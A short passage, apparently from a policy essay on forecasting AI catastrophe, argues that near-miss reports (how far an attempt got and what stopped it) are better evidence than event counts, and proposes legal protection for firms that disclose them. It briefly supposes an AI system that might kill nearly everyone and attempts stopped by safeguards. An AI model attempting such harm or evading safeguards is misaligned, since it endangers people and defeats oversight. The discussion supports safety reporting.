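This test would not settle whether AI adds a new kind of event. Someone who expects an AI system either to fail early or to kill nearly everyone could agree with the second forecaster about every event size that a decade of data is likely to test. Near misses would be better evidence if reports describe how far each attempt got and what stopped it, because an attempt stopped by a safeguard is more reassuring than one that failed by luck.

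Companies have little reason to publish such reports if they could be sued over them. Abraham and colleagues suggest legal protection for firms that disclose near misses. The workshop's participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports separately from the regulator.
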